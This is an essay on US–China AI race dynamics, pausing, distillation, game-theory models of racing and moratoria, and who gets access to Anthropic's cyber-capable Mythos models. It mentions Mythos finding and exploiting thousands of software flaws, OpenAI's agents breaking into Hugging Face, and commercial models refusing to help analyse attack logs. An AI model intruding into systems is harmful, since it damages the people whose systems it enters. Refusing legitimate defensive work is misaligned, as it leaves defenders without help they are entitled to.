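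Even a lead of only seven months would allow some pauses. OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, or about 7% of that time. An eight-month halt by every American developer would use up the whole lead if Chinese developers kept going at the same pace. The United States also has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with 15% for China. Bessent's claim is persuasive against a long halt that only Americans observe, but much weaker against a delay of a few weeks to repair a known fault.

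### Whether China would slow down

In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown with Chinese cooperation. He also urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

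These replies rejected a package that asked China to slow down while it remained short of chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like on such terms. China might respond differently to an offer of equal restraint, but the US government had not made one. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that it had "flatly rejected" slowing down, citing the race with China. Each government can therefore use the other's refusal to justify its own.

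Other evidence from China is mixed. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, but Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to pursue superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and invest more than $53 billion. Tanner and colleagues describe participants who thought that Chinese companies talk about superintelligence much as American ones do, while government policy focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing evidence of AGI.

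The US and China have taken small steps together. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, although Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Before their next meeting in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither step obliges anyone to delay a model, but together they show that China will discuss release practices. Its refusal of Amodei's proposal is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse every form of restraint.

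### Whether a lead lasts

By Epoch AI's measure, American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, but Chinese companies have matched each level of ability within 14 months. So far, the United States has had to keep renewing its advantage and has not come close to permanent control.

AI that speeds up AI research could widen the leader's advantage. If the leader is seven months ahead and its progress doubles in speed while its rival's stays the same, then seven months later it will be 14 months ahead, measured at the rival's pace. The Council on Foreign Relations raised the possibility that the gap was already widening for this reason. A lead would then be worth more. But the rival may also automate its research, and it may learn from the leader's products. Bessent treats the forecast as settled when he says "nothing else matters," but it is contested.

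### Distillation and the case for wide release

There are good reasons to think wide release helps a country stay ahead. Sales pay for the next generation of models and data centres. Foreign customers who cannot buy American AI may turn to Chinese models, which are often cheaper and can run on the customers' own computers. Several firms were already doing so by July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. After Washington's export-control order on Anthropic interrupted access to American models, many governments in a US-led partnership on AI supply chains wanted reassurance that they would keep their access.

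Release also gives rivals something to copy. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only an ordinary customer's access to the stronger model, not its weights. Developers often distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and the practice is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing systems.

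On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. It named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

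It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. The official has an interest in blaming theft, and people close to the developers have an interest in crediting their skill.

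If the official is right, the case against pausing is weaker in one respect, because an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers who learn from American models. They could still catch up with the existing frontier, but they would need their own methods to overtake it.

Distillation can also make delaying a release more attractive. A state that delays a model's public release but uses the model itself can keep its advantage for longer, because rivals cannot begin distilling the model until they get access. For the company, a late release shortens the profitable period if rivals will catch up on the same date whenever it launches. If they catch up by distillation, a later launch also delays them, so the company loses less profit by waiting. Developers can also make copying harder without withholding a model, for instance by checking who their customers are and blocking suspicious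 patterns of questions, but publishing the weights removes these controls.

### When shared ruin does not deter haste

In theory, two states that both fear a catastrophe might race or hold back, depending on what each can change by waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states close to deploying AGI, where the first to deploy gets nearly all the benefit if the AI is safe and both suffer equally if it is not.

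Suppose that safe AGI is worth 50 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other, and that deployment costs 8. The AI has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe worth −400 to each state. The expected payoff is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 400 − 8, or −48, for the state that goes first and −0.2 × 400, or −80, for the state that comes second. Both states expect a large loss, but going first is better by 32 than coming second.

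If the catastrophe would cost each state 800, the results are −128 and −160. The difference is still 32, because both results include the same expected loss from a catastrophe. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a state would rather go first than second even though it expects to lose by deploying. In the example, the range runs from 10 to 110. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe extends it to 210, so there are more cases in which a state would rush to deploy at an expected loss.

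The problem gets worse when a state trusts its own caution more than its rival's. If it believes that its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying second is worth −120 to it, and deploying first is better by 72. The more such a state fears a catastrophe, the more eager it is to deploy first.

Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would serve as a warning and stop the race, because it would only raise each side's estimate of a loss that cancels out. Sharing the benefits would help more. If the loser could count on about 48% of the prize in the example, neither state would want to go first unless the prize exceeded 210, the point at which it outweighs the danger to both. Tan also proposes that a deployer put up a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed AI without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice what a catastrophe would cost one state, and Tan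 concedes that nobody could pay that much. There is also no regulator to collect the money when the deployers are two great powers.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state does not. If neither deploys, each gets 0, which is far better than −48. As in the assurance game, a state would therefore wait if it were sure its rival would too. Tan excludes this outcome by studying the end of a race in which the rival is assumed to be rushing. The model thus shows what follows if China will not pause, but it is not evidence that China won't. Delay can also make sense in the model when a state can verify that its rival is far from being able to deploy. Near the end of the race, such knowledge becomes dangerous, because a state that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

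### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. Each state either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. "Pausing" here means developing with full precautions, so a state that pauses is slower but can still win.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, each has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82% with the settings in the paper's main example. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows what self-interested states would do at different severities of catastrophe. A severity of 1 means that catastrophe is as much worse than a safe defeat as a safe defeat is worse than victory.

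| Situation | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner gains everything | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| As above, with more uncertainty about the technology | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Never | Above 2.2 |
| Equal states, loser receives 30% of the benefit | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Never | Above 5.9 |
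| Leader has a 90% chance of winning, winner gains everything | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

In the third row, a safe defeat is worth 0.3 and the costs keep the same unit, the value of a safe victory.

States have more reason to pause when the outcome of a race is uncertain, because sprinting does less to secure victory. A clear leader may pause alone, since it will probably win anyway and its own system is the most likely source of danger. The follower keeps racing unless a catastrophe would be very harmful, because haste gives it the best chance of winning. Where the states could end up either both pausing or both racing, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if it is confident the other will too.

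An official who thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe counts the harm of catastrophe, beyond that of defeat, as zero. Both states then race in every row of the table. Bessent's remark comes close to this position, so much of his disagreement with supporters of a pause may be about how bad a Chinese victory would be rather than how China would behave.

The two models differ most in what a pause by one state can achieve. In Tan's model, a state that holds back does not change the danger, because its rival deploys an equally risky system anyway. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses against an equal, racing rival lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12.3%, because it may still win with a safe system. If both pause, the chance falls to zero. The harm from a catastrophe therefore no longer cancels out when a state compares pausing with racing, and great enough harm makes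 pausing worthwhile. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, no amount of harm would make pausing against a racing rival worthwhile, as in Tan's model.

Timing matters more to the disagreement than how the prize is divided. Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, but the same assumption in the first row of the table still allows a joint pause. In the moratorium paper, two states choose a policy of racing or pausing at the start, while Tan's states are about to deploy. Both may be right about different stages, in which case an agreement is easier to reach early.

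Neither model shows where the United States and China now stand. The 15% risk is an estimate from surveys of researchers, and the assumption that full precautions remove all danger is optimistic. The moratorium paper treats each state as one decision-maker that chooses once, but real governments face elections and can change course. It cites open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that states increasingly fear a loss of control, but the US government's response in September 2026 shows that such fears need not change policy. Two of the seven researchers who wrote the paper work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

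### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A state that wants an advantage from AI also wants to use the models itself, and it may resist a developer's limits on that use. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military uses but asked for assurances that the department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The company argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The department held that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own.

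In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, the department declared it a supply-chain risk. Officials normally use this label for suppliers that might let an enemy tamper with military systems, and it can stop other contractors from using the company's products in defence work. A presidential memorandum went further in June, ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, as Tanner and colleagues report.

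Within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. The agreement allowed lawful uses in general, but OpenAI said it excluded mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, and let OpenAI keep control of its safety systems. A few days later, after criticism that the wording was too loose, OpenAI had the limits on surveillance made more explicit. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department accepted limits close to those Anthropic wanted. The department may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier that claimed the right to interpret them.

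The courts reached conflicting conclusions about two parallel designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

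The appeals court's reasoning also applies to developers other than Anthropic. A main safety argument for hosted release is that the developer can change or withdraw a model on its own servers. But if an army depends on the model, the same control could let a private company interfere with an operation. Any supplier that keeps control of its safety systems, as OpenAI said it would, poses some version of this problem. A military customer therefore has reason to prefer a model that it can run and modify itself, even if this removes the developer's means of preventing misuse.

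The lost $200 million contract was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The designation could cost more if contractors drop Claude for other work too. Anthropic's refusal was an act of unilateral restraint, made with no assurance that other developers would also refuse. The department found a replacement the same day, so the refusal did little to limit what the military could do with AI, unless it helped OpenAI win similar terms.

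## Who asks for access and who gets it first

Curi and Caputo found that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, by April 2026. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which was in a dispute with Anthropic. The company was not selling the model to the public, and banks, public agencies and foreign governments were also asking for access.

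An access demand is a request by users, firms, researchers or governments for a model that its developer is withholding from them. Withholding a model because it is dangerous tends to create such demands, because a more dangerous model is also more useful to those who must defend against it. For example, if a model can find unknown flaws in a bank's software, the bank wants to run it before criminals get something similar, and the developer's warnings make the bank more anxious to have it.

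### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its model Mythos on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release it generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mythos found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance and worked out how to attack many of them. Before offering models like it widely, Anthropic wanted to develop safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

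Anthropic gave the model to trusted partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners were the technology companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay.

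In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The original partners had by then found over 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them had become the slowest part of the work. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools eventually, far more than the programme's 200 members.

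### Banks and governments in the queue

Large American banks were among the first to get Anthropic's Mythos model. In *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026) report that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had confirmed by late April that they had it, and that Bank of America and Citigroup were testing it. Some banks without access questioned whether JPMorgan had received an advantage. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European bank with access.

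The president of Germany's central bank, Joachim Nagel, wanted all institutions to have the model to keep competition fair, according to Retail Banker International. His bank also called on the European Union to demand access, The Next Web reported. In April, Anthropic planned to give European banks access soon, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2026). They still lacked access in mid-May, when Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) described an arrangement for the company to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

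Japan's three largest banks asked the US government for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Their officials met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May, and the American side signalled that it would consider their request favourably, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. A day later, a source told Reuters that the banks expected access in about two weeks. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Indian payment companies had been asking Anthropic directly since April.

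Public agencies responsible for defence did not always get early access either. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American banks and power plants protect themselves, did not have Mythos in April, although the NSA did. CISA got it in June, but the White House had not yet set clear rules for using it, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

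The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, in September, three months after selected partners did (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). The US export order in June contributed to the unequal treatment by cutting ENISA off while early partners such as Cisco kept the preview, according to Constantin. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including Astra (AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*).

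American organisations generally got access first. Two good reasons for this are that American companies write much of the software used around the world and that Anthropic could vet them more easily. But CISA, which had lost more than a third of its workforce, had to wait. This suggests that the order also depended on which organisations had good contacts and enough staff to pursue a request.

### OpenAI's programme for verified defenders

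In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests, to users who had passed identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In May it added a limited preview of a newer version, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

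Under OpenAI's system, the public could buy the ordinary model, and defenders could apply for a less restricted one. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from everyone outside its programme, including people who wanted it for work unrelated to security. OpenAI's approach serves more people, but the public version's safeguards have to withstand misuse by any customer, and impostors have more opportunities to get into a larger verified group. The companies may also have faced different dangers, since Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos substantially better at attacks than any model it had tested.

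The two systems soon became more alike. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which passes risky questions about security and biology to an older model, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for its partners. In October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply and qualify, and moved its Glasswing partners into one of them.

### What a head start is worth

A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes the details later, often after 90 days, to give defenders extra time. AI weakens this protection because an attacker with a good model can find the same flaw independently. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether a developer should give defenders the model itself before it reaches attackers.

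In this game, the developer decides how many weeks defenders will have the new model to themselves. Defenders must find a flaw, then write, test and distribute a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Attackers only need to find the flaw and write a working attack. They can also wait for the patch and use it to find the flaw.

Each step has a weekly chance of success, which is higher with better models. Landolt and colleagues estimated these chances by having GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and interpret published test results. For example, the estimated weekly chance of turning a known flaw into an attack was 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview. The table gives average times for a single flaw, calculated from these estimates, and excludes attacks that start from a patch.

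| Who has Mythos Preview | Attackers have a working attack after | Defenders distribute a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos to both sides saves defenders three weeks and attackers more than four and a half, which doubles the attackers' lead. Defenders finish before attackers if only defenders have it.

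In the full game, with two flaws and a period of 48 weeks, the developer weighs protecting defenders against the drawbacks of delaying general release. Its best choice for Mythos is to give defenders a head start of 24 weeks. Compared with releasing the model to everybody at once, this lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, or by about a fifth. Landolt and colleagues also varied the estimated success rates at random in a version of the game with one flaw. For Mythos, a head start was better than both immediate release and complete withholding in 95% of cases.

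The case for some head start is much stronger than the case for 24 weeks. There are no public data on how much a developer loses from each week of delay, so the researchers had to choose a figure. With one flaw, the best head start is only 12 weeks. The game also assumes that the developer cares about harm to defenders, but a company may care only partly.

Early results from one partner are encouraging. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. Everyone who installs the Firefox update benefits, even without access to Mythos. However, in the game all defenders get the model at once, and attackers cannot get anything as good until the developer releases it. The actual programme has 200 members and the developer's rivals are close behind, so neither assumption holds.

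### Which people are actually delayed

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops the assumption that attackers have to wait. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get similar capabilities. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal a model, distil one, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software often can't do any of these, so a restriction meant to delay attackers may delay defenders more.

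In Commey's main example, well-resourced attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take 1.43 years. After a year, an attacker has a 61% chance of having found one, and a defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the weights at the start would have raised both chances to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender.

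Publishing may still be the wrong choice. Casual criminals would probably never have found a substitute, so nearly all their access would come from the release. The developer also cannot undo a release. And a model may be more useful for attack than for defence, in which case releasing it can do more harm than good even if attackers gain less access than defenders.

Commey also calculates the chance that a head start works, meaning that a chosen defender puts protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If *d* is the rate at which defenders finish, *a* the rate at which attackers find substitutes and *t* the length of the head start in years, the chance is

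*d*/(*d* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *a*)*t*)).

In the main example, defenders need an average of about five months (*d* = 2.5) and *a* is 0.95. A one-year head start then works 70% of the time, and the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues suggest would work 58% of the time. If defenders needed two years and attackers only three months, a one-year head start would work 11% of the time, and a longer one would hardly improve the odds. Helping defenders install patches faster can therefore be more useful than extending their exclusive access.

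Commey then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders a head start, then publish the weights with safeguards | 31.3% |
| Keep access under the developer's control | 18.3% |
| Publish the weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Safeguards on open weights do well in Commey's analysis because they deter casual misuse, even though experts can remove them. The percentages are shares of the combinations of values, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on which values Commey considers plausible. Keeping control is best in 32% of combinations with a wider range of values and in 8% with a narrower range. Nobody has measured how long real attackers take to find a substitute for a withheld model, or how soon defenders use access to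 improve protection, so the results cannot show whether Anthropic chose correctly.

### Companies that want open weights

Some defenders need a model that no supplier can restrict. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the site's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. According to Commey, commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they ran themselves, which also kept the sensitive records in-house. A trusted-access programme could have met this need only if Hugging Face had already been a member or the supplier could have approved it within hours. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a self-hosted model ready for emergencies.

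On 24 July, an open letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* made the general case for open models. Microsoft organised it, and 235 companies signed, including NVIDIA, Amazon, the startup investor Y Combinator and, later, OpenAI. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets it as an attempt to discourage the US government from limiting open models in the name of safety. The letter argues that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". It says open models let many people look for and fix weaknesses. It also defends distillation as a normal technique.

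Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it published a reply in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyber and biological attacks and of authoritarian governments overtaking the United States. He also called for action against large-scale distillation, but said Anthropic had never supported a ban on open weights.

Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run models on, and startups want cheap models that they can adapt and that no supplier can withdraw. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which open models can undercut. Four of the signatories, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation, supported open weights but also accepted privileged access to a closed model as launch partners in Project Glasswing.

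The letter's argument is strongest for models whose capabilities are already widely available. It is weaker for a model like Mythos in April, because thousands of flaws were still unrepaired and attackers could have begun using the weights the day they were released. Small organisations may also lack the hardware to run open-weight models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital is likely to own.

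### Researchers who want to check safety claims

Outside researchers want access so they can check whether a company's claims about its model are true. When a company withholds a model, the public has to take its word that the model is dangerous and that its safeguards work. A company might exaggerate the danger to impress customers or understate it to avoid regulation. The British institute's tests of Mythos independently supported the claim that it was dangerous. In June, Anthropic listed safety testers among the groups it would prioritize in later expansions of access.

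Researchers who can use a model may not be free to test it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service can forbid experiments that reveal weaknesses, and that researchers who run them may lose their accounts or face legal action. They ask companies to promise to protect good-faith research. They also object to programmes in which a company selects the researchers, because the company can favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it.

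The kind of access also matters. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who can only send questions and read answers will miss problems. Access to the weights and internal calculations lets testers search for failures more systematically, and documents about training show them where to look. Giving more people access to the weights also increases the risk of theft. Researchers could reduce that risk by working on the company's premises or computers, but they would then depend on the company they are assessing.

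### Business customers and ordinary users

Many business customers care more about a model's results than about using it directly. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it told Axios that the model's safeguards were deliberately conservative and would divert some legitimate security work. In August it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs but cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that people who receive only such outputs pose a much lower risk than people who can give the model any instruction. Customers who want to test their defences with simulated attacks still need fuller access.

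Ordinary users usually have no such security argument, but they can still make a company reverse a decision. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others missed its warmth and compared losing it to losing a friend. The next day OpenAI said it would bring the model back for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on had been a mistake.

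OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and the model became the subject of the Raine family's lawsuit that August. Some users wanted it back for qualities close to those that worried its critics. A company can switch off a hosted model at any time, but users who have grown attached to it make that decision harder, and the most attached may be those at greatest risk. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 after two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

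### Whether the developer should choose

A company that gives a valuable model to some firms and refuses others can affect which of them succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a model that finds unknown flaws could improve those products while competitors wait. Selective access also suits the developer commercially, because the developer can limit the danger and still charge for the model.

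Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA were among the launch partners, and all four had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. This gives some grounds for suspecting that financial ties influenced the selection. But these companies also make software and hardware that billions of people depend on, so a neutral judge might well have chosen them too. The list alone does not show which reason mattered more.

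Defenders of selective access reply that the alternatives are to give the model to everyone or to no one. A general release in April would have armed attackers before the repairs were ready. Withholding the model entirely would have left the flaws in place until somebody else found them, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. While his industry was still seeking access, Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said that everyone was trying to get the model but that it was right to restrict it for now. His view carries some weight because his bank stood to gain from wider access.

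This reply justifies having a selected group, but not letting the developer choose it. Exclusion harms some organisations more than others. A repair to Linux protects an excluded bank once it is installed, but nobody repairs the bank's own private software. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, this route matters more to attackers when users install patches slowly, so a slow organisation outside the programme could be in more danger for a time.

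A fairer system could publish its criteria, explain refusals and let applicants appeal. It could also forbid partners from using early access to develop products for sale until their competitors have the model, though that rule would be hard to enforce against security companies, which protect others through the products they sell. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. Its October programme lets security teams apply instead of waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still runs it.

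## Governments and regulators as judges of release

A public authority is the obvious alternative to letting a developer choose who gets a dangerous model. The US government began to take on this role in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Officials do not profit from selling a model, but their wish to protect their careers, agencies and political allies affects how they judge a release.

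### What officials fear

An official who allows a release that ends in disaster can expect blame, because the victims know they were harmed and the official's approval is on record. Holding back a useful model also does harm, but few people notice. A hospital may never connect a cyberattack with the delay of a model that could have helped it fix its software beforehand. Drug regulators face the same imbalance. Patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely become known to the public, while Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration became a national hero in 1962 for keeping thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, off the American market.

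In a hypothetical example, a month of government testing is certain to find any serious fault in a model. Releasing a faulty model would do the public 100 units of harm, and a month's delay would do 5. The test is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 5%. An official who expects all the blame for a faulty release but only a fifth of the blame for a delay will insist on the test whenever the chance is above 1%. If the official instead fears blame for losing the country's lead and counts the delay as 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20%.

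Officials also depend on companies for information. A developer has usually studied its model for months before the government sees it, and it employs the people who can best explain the results. When the government tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Such help speeds up a review, and without it officials may struggle to tell whether an alarming demonstration reveals a serious fault or a trivial one. But it also gives the company some influence over what its examiners learn.

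### From testing agreements to an executive order

On his first day in office in 2025, President Trump rescinded a requirement that AI companies share their safety test results with the government. Mythos Preview changed the administration's approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting about the model. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

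The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the models. Companies agreed to supply versions with few or no safeguards, which let testers measure what the underlying model can do. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and related research. They make the government less dependent on companies' own reports, though it still relies on the companies to supply the models.

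Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May, and the White House had invited executives to watch. Tom's Hardware reported that the draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model before wider release. Trump cancelled the ceremony because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to endanger that lead (O'Brien, 2026, in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

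On 2 June he signed a revised order that shortened the review to at most 30 days. For a company whose model will lead the market for six months, a 90-day wait could use up half of the profitable period, and a 30-day wait a sixth.

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to set up the following arrangements within 60 days:

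- A classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- A way for developers and the government to choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The order also bars using these provisions to create any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

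A voluntary framework can still put pressure on companies. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, found no penalty for refusing to take part, but warned that a company that refuses may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner.

Keeping the threshold secret has advantages, because a published test could show foreign states which capabilities worry Washington, and companies could train their models to score just below the limit. But outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applies a secret threshold equally to every company. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order as a step in the right direction, but told O'Brien that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" it against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Another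 law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), noted that the head of an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, makes the final decision.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and less than three months after the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

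On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

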